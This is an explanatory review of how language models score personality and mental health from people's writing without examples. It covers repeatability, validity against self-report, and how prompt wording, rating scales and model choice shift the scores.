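# Rating personality and mental health from text with language models: reliability and demographic bias

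## What zero-shot psychological rating is and how it is judged

In zero-shot psychological rating, a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, scores a person's personality or mental state from something the person wrote or said. The user supplies the text and an instruction, and the model returns a number. "Zero-shot" means that the model receives no example texts with correct scores and no further training for the task. The number represents a construct, a quality such as extraversion, depression or stress that psychologists cannot observe directly and have to infer from answers, behaviour or language.

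Zero-shot psychological rating uses language models to assess people from their writing. Two neighbouring lines of research use much the same vocabulary, but one uses models to simulate people and the other tests the models' own psychological properties. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates all three and holds that each needs its own standards of evaluation. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026), the experimenters tested the models themselves, giving several of them a standard personality questionnaire twenty times each. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on openness, against 3.98 in a human comparison sample. This score describes how GPT-5 fills in a questionnaire and does not show how well it can judge a person's openness from their writing.

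Most work on personality uses the Big Five, five broad traits. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness covers order and responsibility, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness covers warmth and cooperativeness, and neuroticism covers a tendency toward worry and low mood. Some researchers reverse the neuroticism score and call it emotional stability. Psychologists derived the traits from ordinary language. From the 1930s on, they had people rate others on long lists of adjectives and looked for adjectives whose ratings were correlated.

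### One rating from start to finish

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, used a procedure similar to that of many later studies. They collected the 200 most recent status updates from each of 1,000 adult Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The updates averaged 17 words. An invented example is "Fence finally done. Four friends came to help and stayed till midnight."

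The researchers joined 20 updates into a chunk of roughly 340 words and sent it to versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced. They began the prompt with "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions", asked the model to consider how personality might show in what people post online, set a scale from 1 to 5 for each trait, and ended with "Provide only the numbers." A reply might be 3, 4, 4, 4, 2, where the third number is the chunk's extraversion score.

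Two hundred updates make ten chunks, each with its own extraversion score. If these scores were 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4 and 3, the user's score would be their average, 3.7. Peters and Matz used chunks because models at the time could accept only a limited amount of text, but averaging also reduces the effect of one unusual week. They sent each query three times and averaged the results again, so each final trait score drew on thirty replies.

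The instruction doesn't define a score of 3, which could mean the average Facebook user, the average adult or the middle of the scale. On a questionnaire, however, a 3 is the average of a person's answers to fixed items. A model with no scored examples cannot learn how those averages are distributed in a given group of people. This causes much of the error in later studies.

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, told GPT-4o to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 to +0.5. One reply gave extraversion 0.2, neuroticism 0.3, agreeableness 0.1, conscientiousness −0.1 and openness 0.3. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The scores still varied slightly between runs, so they ran everything four times and averaged the scores.

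Researchers often score each day separately when a psychological state changes over time. In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, participants recorded video diaries for 14 to 21 days and the models estimated depression for each day. A person's mean across days estimates their usual level for between-person comparisons, and the daily deviations from that mean measure within-person variation. Researchers can also average across models, as Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) did with scores from seven models in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*.

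### Word counts and trained models

Long before language models could follow instructions, researchers scored psychological qualities from text by counting words. A researcher lists words for each category, such as "nose", "bones" and "skin" for the body, and a program counts how often they occur. The most widely used tool of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose 2007 version had 64 categories, according to *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013). Anyone can check such a count by hand, and the same text always yields the same result.

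Counting words ignores their context. "Depressed" and "maybe I'm depressed" add the same amount to a tally. Counting also depends on the word list, and a list that includes "worthless" can miss "unworthy". Both examples come from *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that researchers validate text measures as thoroughly as questionnaires. Common words are also ambiguous. *Beyond rating scales* (Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz, 2023) notes that one standard dictionary lists at least 52 senses of "play", and contrasts a person who feels "great" with one whose life is "a great mess".

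Supervised models, the other predecessor, learn from labelled data. The researcher gathers texts from hundreds or thousands of people who have also filled in a questionnaire, then trains an algorithm to predict their scores from features of the language. Kjell and colleagues report a correlation of .72 between these predictions and rating scales, rising to .85 when a language model is used to represent words in context. Their texts were answers to open-ended survey questions, often about the same state the scale measures, which makes the task easier than detecting neuroticism in a year of Facebook posts.

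Training also teaches the system the questionnaire's own scale along with the language. But it requires labelled data, which a researcher must collect for each construct and perhaps again for each new kind of text. Zero-shot rating needs no labelled training data, though it may be less accurate. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-report was lowest for zero-shot scoring and rose with the degree of customisation.

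### What researchers compare the scores with

Researchers cannot measure extraversion or depression directly, so they compare the model's score with a reference measure, though every available reference has faults.

Researchers most often judge these ratings against self-report questionnaires. Personality questionnaires range from ten items to 100 or more. A familiar questionnaire for symptoms is the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ). On its nine-item form, people report how often in the past two weeks they have had problems such as low mood, poor sleep or poor appetite. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. The PTSD Checklist similarly measures symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

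On average, people seem to flatter themselves very little when they rate their own personality, although this is the standing complaint about self-report. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, compared self-ratings with ratings by people who knew them and found a mean standardised difference of only −.038. Some people may still overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, since these errors can cancel out in the mean. Symptom totals have a further problem, because people with different forms of depression can get the same score. One person might score 6 on the PHQ from sleeplessness, fatigue and lost appetite at 2 points each, and another from hopelessness and self-blame at 3 points each, though their diaries would read quite differently.

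A clinical interview allows follow-up questions, and a trained interviewer can tell grief from depressive illness. But interviews are slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small. The results also depend on what the patient discloses and on the interviewer's judgement, and a yes-or-no diagnosis does not record differences in severity.

Ratings by other people come from friends and relatives, who know far more than any text contains, or from strangers who read the same text as the model. Strangers make the fairer comparison but agree poorly with each other. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined 263 samples totaling 44,178 rated people. When strangers had only writing or electronic messages to judge from, the correlation between two raters ranged from .09 for emotional stability to .23 for extraversion, lower than for strangers who watched and heard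 the person. The text-only correlations are rough because each is based on three or four samples and about 240 people.

The remedy for disagreement among raters is to average more of them. If two single raters correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

When r = .30, a typical value in the meta-analysis, averaging ten raters brings reliability above .80. When r = .13, the value for conscientiousness judged from text, 27 raters are needed. A study that compares a model with only two or three readers is therefore using a noisy reference. Low agreement in such a study may be due to the readers as much as to the model.

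### Repeatability and validity

Repeatability is how closely scores match when the same model scores the same text again under the same instruction. It is necessary but easily overrated, since a model that gave everyone a 3 would be useless despite being perfectly repeatable.

Validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is named after. Evidence for it includes convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, a model's depression scores should rise and fall with PHQ totals. It also includes discriminant validity, which is the absence of strong agreement with measures of something else. If a model's depression scores correlate .50 with both a depression questionnaire and an anxiety questionnaire, the model may be picking up general distress and nothing specific to depression, despite the respectable convergent result. Some overlap is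 expected because people with depression are often anxious too, so it is useful to compare these correlations with the correlation between the two questionnaires.

### Correlation and error

Correlation and error measure different aspects of agreement, and a model's scores can do well on one and badly on the other. The Pearson correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on the line's position or steepness, as long as the line isn't flat. Signed error is the model's score minus the reference score, so a positive value means overestimation. Absolute error is the size of that difference without its sign.

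Take five people who rate themselves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some trait, and a model that scores them as follows.

| Person | Self-report | Model score | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 3.2 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 3 | 3.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 5 | 3.8 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mean | 3 | 3.4 | +0.4 | 1.04 |

Every model score equals 2.8 plus 0.2 times the self-report, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1. But the scores are off by 1.04 points on average, on a scale that spans four points. The mean signed error, +0.4, understates this inaccuracy because the underestimate for E partly cancels the large overestimate for A.

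Which figure matters depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher who wants to know whether extraverts have more friends needs only the ordering and relative spacing of people, which these scores preserve perfectly. A clinic that follows up with everyone scoring 4 or above would call D and E if it used the self-reports, but nobody if it used the model's scores. A sample of known self-reports would make it possible to estimate the line relating the two sets of scores and undo the compression, but the method would then no longer be strictly zero-shot.

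Real data also show that a model's scores can be close to self-reports without tracking differences between people. Piastra and Catellani measured accuracy as 1 minus the root mean square error, which is similar to absolute error but weights large misses more heavily. A score of 1 is perfect. GPT-4o reached a decent-looking .759 for openness, scored from the Twitter messages of 294 people, but its scores correlated at −.04 with self-reports, so they carried practically no information about who was more open than whom. The numbers were close because most of these people rated themselves as fairly open and the model rated most of them that way too. The self-reports had a standard deviation of 0.15, so a program that gave everyone the group average would have scored about .85, higher than the model.

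Neuroticism showed the opposite pattern in the same authors' larger set of student essays, with the lowest accuracy of the five traits (.567) but the highest correlation (.283). Its accuracy was low because GPT-4o's average rating was 0.375, far above the students' own average of −0.011. A reader who saw only one of the two statistics would rank the traits in nearly the wrong order.

### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

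Both the model's score and the reference contain random error, and random error pulls correlations toward zero. Psychologists call this attenuation. The classical formula uses each measure's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the model score × reliability of the reference).

If the reliabilities are .70 and .80, the square root of their product is about .75. A true correlation of .56 would then appear in the data as .56 × .75, or about .42. Even a model that tracked the construct perfectly apart from random noise would not be expected to show a correlation above about .75.

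Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, estimating the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The estimate depends heavily on which kind of reliability they use. Connelly and Ones report an observed correlation of .40 between people's ratings of their own extraversion and a friend's ratings of it. Correcting for the instability of both ratings over time raises it to .51. If the correction on the friend's side also covers disagreement among friends, it rises to .70. All three figures are legitimate, but the .70 applies to the pooled view of very many friends, which nobody has in practice. The uncorrected figure is the relevant one for someone who must act on a single score.

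The formula can be particularly misleading for language models because it corrects only for random error. If a model mistakes dry humour for hostility every time, its repeatability stays high and the formula doesn't correct the mistake. Averaging thirty runs of the same model reduces random variation but leaves its systematic errors, whereas thirty human raters make somewhat different systematic errors, which can partly cancel out.

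### What counts as a good correlation

The best-known benchmarks for correlations come from the statistician Jacob Cohen, who labelled .1 small, .3 medium and .5 large. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cohen meant these as a last resort for planning studies. For research on individual differences, it cites values that Gignac and Szodorai derived from published results, in which .11 is relatively small, .19 typical and .29 relatively large. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (2021) argues outright against this kind of benchmark.

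Comparing zero-shot ratings with published correlations in personality research calls for caution, because many of those correlations are between different things, such as conscientiousness and school grades. Two measures of the same trait ought to agree more closely. A correlation of .29 may be large for a trait and an outcome but modest for two supposed measures of extraversion.

Agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others is a closer match. Connelly and Ones found these average correlations, adjusted to a single rater but not corrected for unreliability.

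| Rater | Emotional stability | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | .43 | .48 | .43 | .37 | .42 |
| Friend | .33 | .40 | .37 | .29 | .38 |
| Work colleague | .14 | .24 | .20 | .23 | .18 |
| Stranger | .08 | .22 | .12 | .09 | .13 |

A model that correlates .30 with self-report does about as well as a friend on agreeableness, somewhat worse than a friend on the other traits, and clearly better than a stranger on all of them. Since the model has only text, the stranger is arguably the right comparison. Closeness helps most with emotional stability, where the correlation rises from .08 for strangers to .43 for friends, presumably because people do not share their worries with new acquaintances. How much they share may also differ between a diary and a status update, which is one reason to expect results to vary with the kind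 of text.

The benchmark is less firm than the table suggests. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, collected 1,554 reports on 921 people through an opt-in website and found agreement between self and informant reports of .63 to .72 for every trait except openness. A model at .30 falls far short of an acquaintance by that standard. The benchmark also depends on the number of raters. One friend's rating of extraversion correlates .40 with self-report, but given how well friends agree with each other, the average of three friends should reach about .50. A score pooled over several models should therefore be compared with a pooled human rating.

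A correlation can also be converted into a rate of correct guesses. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed and each is split at its middle. With a correlation of .30, the model puts a person in the correct half about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The rate is 63 per cent at .40 and 82 per cent at .85, the highest correlation that Kjell and colleagues cite for trained models. A correlation that is respectable for research on groups can therefore still mean that individual ratings are little better than guesses.

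## How far scores change between runs, prompts, scales and models

A zero-shot rating depends on the text and on the researcher's choice of model, instruction wording, scale and number of runs to average. To measure the effect of these choices, researchers keep the text fixed and change one choice at a time. Several of the most careful experiments scored film reviews, counselling sessions or customer surveys, so their figures are only a rough guide for personality and depression.

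### Repeat runs

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between texts, as opposed to differences between runs on the same text:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between runs).

A low intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs can mean that the model's scores are erratic or that the texts hardly differ. Suppose the variance between texts is 0.50 and the variance between repeated scores of the same text is 0.05. The ICC is then 0.50 / 0.55, or .91. If the variance between texts is only 0.05, the same variance between runs gives an ICC of .50. Papers also use different versions of the ICC. If a second run scores every text half a point higher, the shift lowers ICC(2,1) but not ICC(3,1).

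Setting the temperature to 0 raises the ICC because it removes the randomness in how a model picks its answer. The model computes a probability for each possible answer and then draws one. Suppose it gives 60 per cent to "3" and 40 per cent to "4". At a temperature of 1, ten runs will return about six 3s and four 4s. At 0, every run returns 3, the most probable answer. The underlying probabilities are the same at both settings, and the average of the ten varied runs, about 3.4, holds more information than a 3 repeated ten times.

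In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored other models' answers on a scale from misaligned to aligned. Three runs at temperature 0 gave an ICC of .977, and 94 per cent of the scores were identical. Scores at temperature 0 and temperature 0.3 had a rank correlation of .96.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical scores, because tiny rounding differences in the computation and unannounced provider updates can still change them (*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, 2025). Some newer models don't offer a temperature setting. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) report in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* that Google ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and that OpenAI tells users to leave the setting out when a model's reasoning is switched on.

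Agreement between runs also depends on how the model is accessed. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-4o mini rated metaphors on qualities such as familiarity in two separate sessions. Ratings from the two sessions correlated at .98 or higher through the API, the interface that programs use, and at .66 to .91 through the ChatGPT website.

Near-perfect repeatability does not show that a model's scores are valid. In *LLM predictive scoring and validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 read what roughly 10,000 baseball fans had written about a game and predicted the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given. Its predictions agreed to within one point across three runs 99.9 per cent of the time, but they were within one point of the fan's own rating only 67 per cent of the time. Even that figure overstates the model's skill, because about half of the fans gave a 9 or a 10, and a program that always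 answered 9 would have been within one point for all of them.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each score 18 simulated counselling sessions three times, on five scales from 1 to 5. Fifteen counselling experts rated the same sessions. The reliability of a single run (ICC) ranged from .33 to .96. The lowest values were on the scale for how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against change. The models scored nearly every session between 4 and 5 on that scale, leaving little variance between sessions, which lowers the ICC.

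All four models rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average. The models also disagreed with the experts about which sessions were better. The experts gave an average of 2.39 to sessions where the AI counsellor had minimal instructions and 3.22 to sessions where it followed a structured procedure. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all scored the minimal-instruction sessions higher. Individual experts agreed poorly with each other (ICCs of .26 or less), but each session's reference score was the average of eight to ten experts' ratings.

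Poor repeatability limits validity through the attenuation described earlier. Even with a perfectly reliable reference, an ICC of .33 caps the correlation at .57, and an ICC of .96 caps it at .98. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites retest reliabilities of .76 to .84 over eight weeks for a standard Big Five questionnaire. An ICC of .98 across repeat runs doesn't show that a model is steadier than the questionnaire, because people answer the questionnaire afresh after two months, whereas the model is given the same text again. A fair comparison would need new texts from the same people.

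### Rewording the instruction

The best evidence that prompt wording hardly matters comes from *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026). Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski did the work while employed there. The paper's software has GPT models rate texts from 0 to 100 on attributes such as populism. The researchers worded one rating task in 100 ways, from a terse 32-word prompt to 563 words of mock Shakespeare, and the correlations barely changed. They limit the claim to clear prompts that mean the same thing.

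Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) point out in *The signal is the ceiling* that all 100 versions changed how the task was presented, but not how the model was meant to decide. Their follow-up to the baseball study changed the latter. A plain prompt asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the fan's rating, while a customised prompt told it to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh positives against negatives, and not to over-penalise small complaints. On 9,961 surveys, the customised prompt raised the share of predictions within one point of the fan's rating from 67 to 69 per cent.

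The text itself had a much larger effect than two points. Agreement was 83 to 86 per cent for plainly positive comments and 42 to 44 per cent for comments that mentioned something going wrong. Fans often complained about a queue and still gave the day a 9, and no instruction can fully recover a verdict the fan did not write down.

### Adding trait definitions

Trait definitions had a larger effect in older models. V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*, gave GPT-3, now long superseded, 20 Facebook posts from each of 142 people and asked it to label each person high or low on each trait. They measured success by macro F1, which averages the F1 score for "high" with the equivalent score for "low". The F1 score for "high" combines the proportion of people labelled high who really are high with the proportion of truly high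 people whom the model labels high.

A bare prompt averaged .400 across the five traits. Adding a textbook definition raised the average to .419, a list of words typical of the trait to .441, and two questionnaire items to .454. Combining all three in one prompt lowered the average below that of the bare prompt. For comparison, giving everyone the most common label scored .379, and a model trained on labelled posts scored .518.

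Adding questionnaire items to the prompt raised the score for conscientiousness from .385 to .521, but the score for openness only from .329 to .342. In a sample of 142, a handful of people can produce a difference of .05. With other items from the same questionnaire, the average score stayed between .430 and .454. Without any items, GPT-3 scored .333 on neuroticism, exactly what a program would get by giving everyone the same label. GPT-3 leaned heavily toward labeling people low in neuroticism and high in openness.

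In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test that asked models to answer 1 if a text showed a trait and 0 if it didn't. They used student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts, and set the temperature to 0. GPT-4 received only a simple prompt. Four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) received both a simple prompt and an enriched one, which added a description of the trait, typical behaviours and lists of adjectives. Combining the models, prompts and text sources with five traits made 135 experiments.

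The enriched prompt helped models follow the format. Phi-3 gave unusable replies to at least 80 per cent of the essays under the simple prompt and to none under the enriched one. But the enriched prompt also made models answer "present" more often, whether or not the person had the trait. This can make results misleading, as in the published results for Llama 3.1 on openness, which used Facebook updates from about 250 people.

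| Prompt | "Present" among people with the trait | "Present" among people without it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 61% | 47% | 58.7% |
| Enriched | 82% | 82% | 63.2% |

Under the enriched prompt, Llama's answers no longer helped to distinguish open people from the rest. Its accuracy still rose, because it answered "present" more often and 70 per cent of these people had the label "open". Answering "present" for everyone would have been 70 per cent accurate.

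The layout of the enriched prompt suggests a cause, though Di Cursi and colleagues did not isolate it. The prompt listed behaviours typical of the trait and told the model to answer 1 if the text reflected them, but for 0 it gave only adjectives. A long list of behaviours gives a text many chances to match, and a 700-word essay will probably contain some sign of sociability even if its author is less sociable than most students. Nearly everyone shows some extraversion, but the reference labels recorded whether a person scored above a cut-off, which is a much stricter test.

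A prompt that pushes a model toward answering "present" can help if the model otherwise answers "absent" too often. Mistral had this problem when judging agreeableness from the Facebook updates. With the enriched prompt, it correctly identified 60 per cent of the agreeable people and 62 per cent of the others, the most balanced result in the study. Only 13 of the 135 experiments reached an F1 of .5 for both answers.

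### Reasoning step by step

Asking a model to reason before it answers has had modest effects in studies that measured them. In a 2023 experiment by Ji and colleagues, described by Di Cursi and colleagues, step-by-step prompts improved GPT-3.5's personality judgements, but accuracy on student essays stayed between 50 and 60 per cent. Li and colleagues describe a more structured method, PsyCoT, in which the model works through a questionnaire one item at a time and revises its assessment of the person after each.

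Newer models reason by default, and users can set how much the models reason. Kiuchi and colleagues ran all four of their models at the highest setting, and the models still scored overall quality more than a point higher than the human raters did, so more reasoning evidently isn't enough to match the raters' strictness.

### Scoring the trait or scoring the items

A researcher can ask a model to score a trait such as extraversion directly, or have it fill in a questionnaire as if it were the person and then calculate the trait from the answers. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared the two methods on interviews with 102 people, 96 of them men. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored each trait directly from 1 to 5, and separately answered a ten-item questionnaire with two items per trait.

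The questionnaire method reduced the average gap across the five traits between the model's mean score and the participants' self-report mean, from 0.48 to 0.38 points for GPT-4o and from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. The gap grew in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. The published extraversion gaps are doubtful because, unlike those for the other traits, they don't follow from the item scores in the same paper.

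Part of the improvement came from errors cancelling out. The questionnaire has two items for each trait, one worded toward the trait and one worded away from it, and the scoring reverses the second. GPT-4o's average was off by 0.33 points on "is generally trusting" and by 0.23 in the same direction on "tends to find fault with others". Reversing the second item left a gap of only 0.05 on agreeableness, even though the model had not interpreted the interviews any better. Correlations between the models' answers and the participants' own on single items ranged from −.22 to .26, so there is little sign that the method ranked people more accurately.

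### Yes-or-no answers and numbers

GPT-3's average macro F1 fell from .454 to .230 when V Ganesan and colleagues offered it three labels (high, medium and low) instead of two. Some of this drop comes from having more labels, because the score for giving everyone the most common label also fell, from .379 to .212. But GPT-3's margin over that baseline shrank too, from .075 to .018.

Later models return usable numbers, so asking them for a yes-or-no answer instead discards information about degree. Yes-or-no results also look worse than equivalent numerical ones. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert correlations into rates of correct guesses, Mistral's 60.8 per cent accuracy on agreeableness corresponds to a correlation of about .33. That is higher than the .283 that Piastra and Catellani obtained for neuroticism from student essays, even though 60.8 per cent sounds barely better than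 a coin toss. A fair comparison between models requires converting their results to the same measure.

### Changing the rating scale

Jo and colleagues tested how changing only the scale affects scores. GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. Each model scored every text on 16 scales, which varied in whether they allowed decimals, how many points they had (3, 5, 11 or 21), and whether they were centred on zero (such as −2 to +2) or had no negative numbers (such as 1 to 5). The researchers ran the experiment once with a plain zero-shot prompt and again with a detailed rubric.

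To compare scores from different scales, they converted each one to a position between 0 and 1:

position = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a +1 on a scale from −2 to +2 both become .75 when converted to a range from 0 to 1. If the scale did not affect a model's ratings, each text would land at the same position every time, apart from rounding. Jo and colleagues compared pairs of scales that differed in a single feature and calculated how far the average text moved. They also counted how many texts crossed from one third of the scale to another, for instance from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

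| Feature changed | Average shift (whole scale = 1) | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals or whole numbers | .098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | .098 | 18.2% |
| Centred on zero or not | .085 | 20.3% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, a shift of .10 is 0.4 points. Some movement is unavoidable, because a 3-point scale cannot represent a position of .30. If positions were spread evenly, rounding alone would move them by .125 on average on a 3-point scale, which is most of the .146 that the researchers measured there when they switched between decimals and whole numbers. On a 21-point scale, rounding would explain only about .013 of the measured .078. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the rest, since the three open models ran at a temperature of 1.0, but the experiment did not measure this variation by repeating runs on an unchanged scale.

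The size of the effect depended on what the models were scoring. Depending on the feature, 8 to 10 per cent of film reviews changed category, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of news sentences and 29 to 40 per cent of comments scored for toxicity. Toxicity is unipolar, meaning it runs from absent to strong, while sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites. On scales with decimals, the models put 12 to 22 per cent of comments in the most toxic third when there were no negative numbers, and 47 to 52 per cent when the scale was centred on zero. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although it was the midpoint, so they made little use of the negative half. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for unipolar qualities, though they tested only one such quality.

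Their result is relevant to psychological ratings, though they did not test any traits or symptoms. Depression severity is unipolar in the same way, since it starts from no symptoms. Extraversion has an opposite, introversion, so a scale centred on zero suits it better. It is less clear whether such a scale suits neuroticism. Piastra and Catellani used a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, and GPT-4o's average neuroticism score was far above the students' own. If GPT-4o treated 0 as "no sign of neuroticism", any worry in an essay would have pushed the score above the midpoint. Rescoring the same essays from 1 to 5 would test this explanation.

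A rubric didn't make scores steadier. For each of the three features, the average shift and the share of texts changing category stayed within .007 of their values under the plain prompt. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest in the three open models reduced the average shift by only .006 to .016. For Qwen3.8, the share of texts that changed category when the number of points on the scale changed rose from 19.1 to 22.0 per cent with more reasoning.

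### Changing the model

A newer model does not always match people's own ratings more closely. When Hong and colleagues moved their customised prompt from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, agreement within one point fell from 69 per cent back to 67. With GPT-4.1 mini it fell to 61 per cent, and exact matches dropped from 39 to 20 per cent. They had developed the prompt after studying earlier errors on the same kind of survey, so its advantage may be limited to one model.

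Two models can each score consistently and still disagree with each other. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ICC of .977 with itself, but its scores had a rank correlation of only .60 with a second model's. Hong and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues of fourteen published studies. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from .16 to .69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Replacing one model with another sometimes changed whether a study's main result was statistically significant. Such disagreement is one reason to average scores over several models.

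### Ranking and average level

Asirvatham and colleagues tried 100 wordings and found almost no difference, but in other studies adding a definition or putting a negative number on the scale changed many answers. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the choice of statistic. Asirvatham and colleagues used correlations, which stay the same when everyone's score shifts by the same amount, even if the shift moves many people across a cut-off.

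The data from Jo and colleagues support this explanation. The rank correlation between sentiment scores and human labels stayed between .87 and .95 across every model, prompt and scale, even though changing the scale moved almost a tenth of the reviews into another category. The rank correlations for toxicity were low, from .24 to .38, but they varied far less than the share of comments in the top third. Replacing the plain prompt with the rubric changed the correlations for sentiment and toxicity by less than .01 on average, much as Asirvatham and colleagues would predict.

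Llama's answers on openness were no longer related to the trait at all under the enriched prompt, so the prompt changed more than how often the model answered "present". The GPT-3 results are ambiguous because macro F1 depends on both how often the model gives each label and how well it tells people apart.

Two other differences probably explain the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3 are much weaker than the models that Asirvatham and colleagues used. Also, a reader can point to populism in the words of a speech, whereas a few status updates may barely reveal a person's openness, and the prompt can affect the answer more when the text offers little evidence. Repeating the 100-wording experiment on neuroticism or depression, and comparing average scores as well as correlations, would show how far the reassuring result extends.

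For now, the safest reading depends on how the scores are used. A researcher who relates scores to another variable can worry less about the prompt's wording, if the model is capable and the prompt's meaning stays the same. Anyone who applies a cut-off has to treat the prompt, scale and model as parts of one instrument, and set the cut-off again whenever any of them changes.

### What a study needs to report

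To reproduce a set of scores, researchers need to know exactly which model produced them. Studies should give a dated identifier such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because "GPT-4" covers several models released over more than a year. They should also give the route of access and the dates of the runs, in case the provider changed something without notice. Kiuchi and colleagues could not reach Fable 5 through their API account, so they ran it through a Claude Code subscription. They reported this and warned that they could not separate their Fable 5 results from the effects of that route.

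Readers need to know the temperature, or that the provider fixed it, and the level of reasoning effort. They also need the full prompt, including the scale's end points and labels. "Rated from 1 to 5" is not enough, because the model may take 1 to mean "absent" or "well below average".

Authors should report the number of runs, how they combined them, and which version of the ICC they used. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* adds a check it calls parallel-forms reliability, in which the researcher scores the same texts using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale. Both checks cost little compared with recruiting participants.

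Studies should report separately how often a model gives no valid answer. In the study by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4 gave no valid answer for 4.8 per cent of the Reddit posts, and safety filters caused the failures the researchers inspected. They excluded invalid replies before calculating accuracy, so Phi-3's results on essays with the simple prompt cover fewer than one essay in five. If a model refuses most often when people write about self-harm or abuse, the remaining scores will under-represent the people a mental-health study most needs to include.

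Papers that report a correlation should also report the mean and standard deviation of both the model's scores and the reference scores, or the rate of each answer when the output is yes or no. They should include the model's raw replies where privacy allows, because providers withdraw old models and nobody can then rerun them.

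## Agreement with people's own personality questionnaires

Two studies from 2026 compared zero-shot personality ratings with self-report and reached very different results. Wright and colleagues had seven commercial models score the Big Five from recordings of people talking, and the scores agreed with the speakers' questionnaires about as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually do. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score 518 interview transcripts and found correlations with self-report from −.09 for extraversion to .16 for conscientiousness. Sampling error can't explain the gap. If the true correlation were .40, about 95% of samples of 518 people would give a correlation between about .33 and .47.

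The studies used different texts, questionnaires, models and prompts, so comparing them can't isolate one cause for why their results vary. But the possible effects of some of these differences can be estimated, and several are too small to explain the variation.

### Diaries and streams of thought

Wright and colleagues used recordings from more than 160 people. One group talked about whatever was on their minds, and the other kept short daily video diaries. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) reused the diary group to study mental health and described it in detail. The diary group had 108 adults aged 18 to 40, which leaves perhaps 50 or 60 people in the other group. Each diary participant recorded about 15 diaries, taking roughly a minute each day to describe the day's most significant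 event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. A diary averaged 120 words, so each person supplied about 1,800 words.

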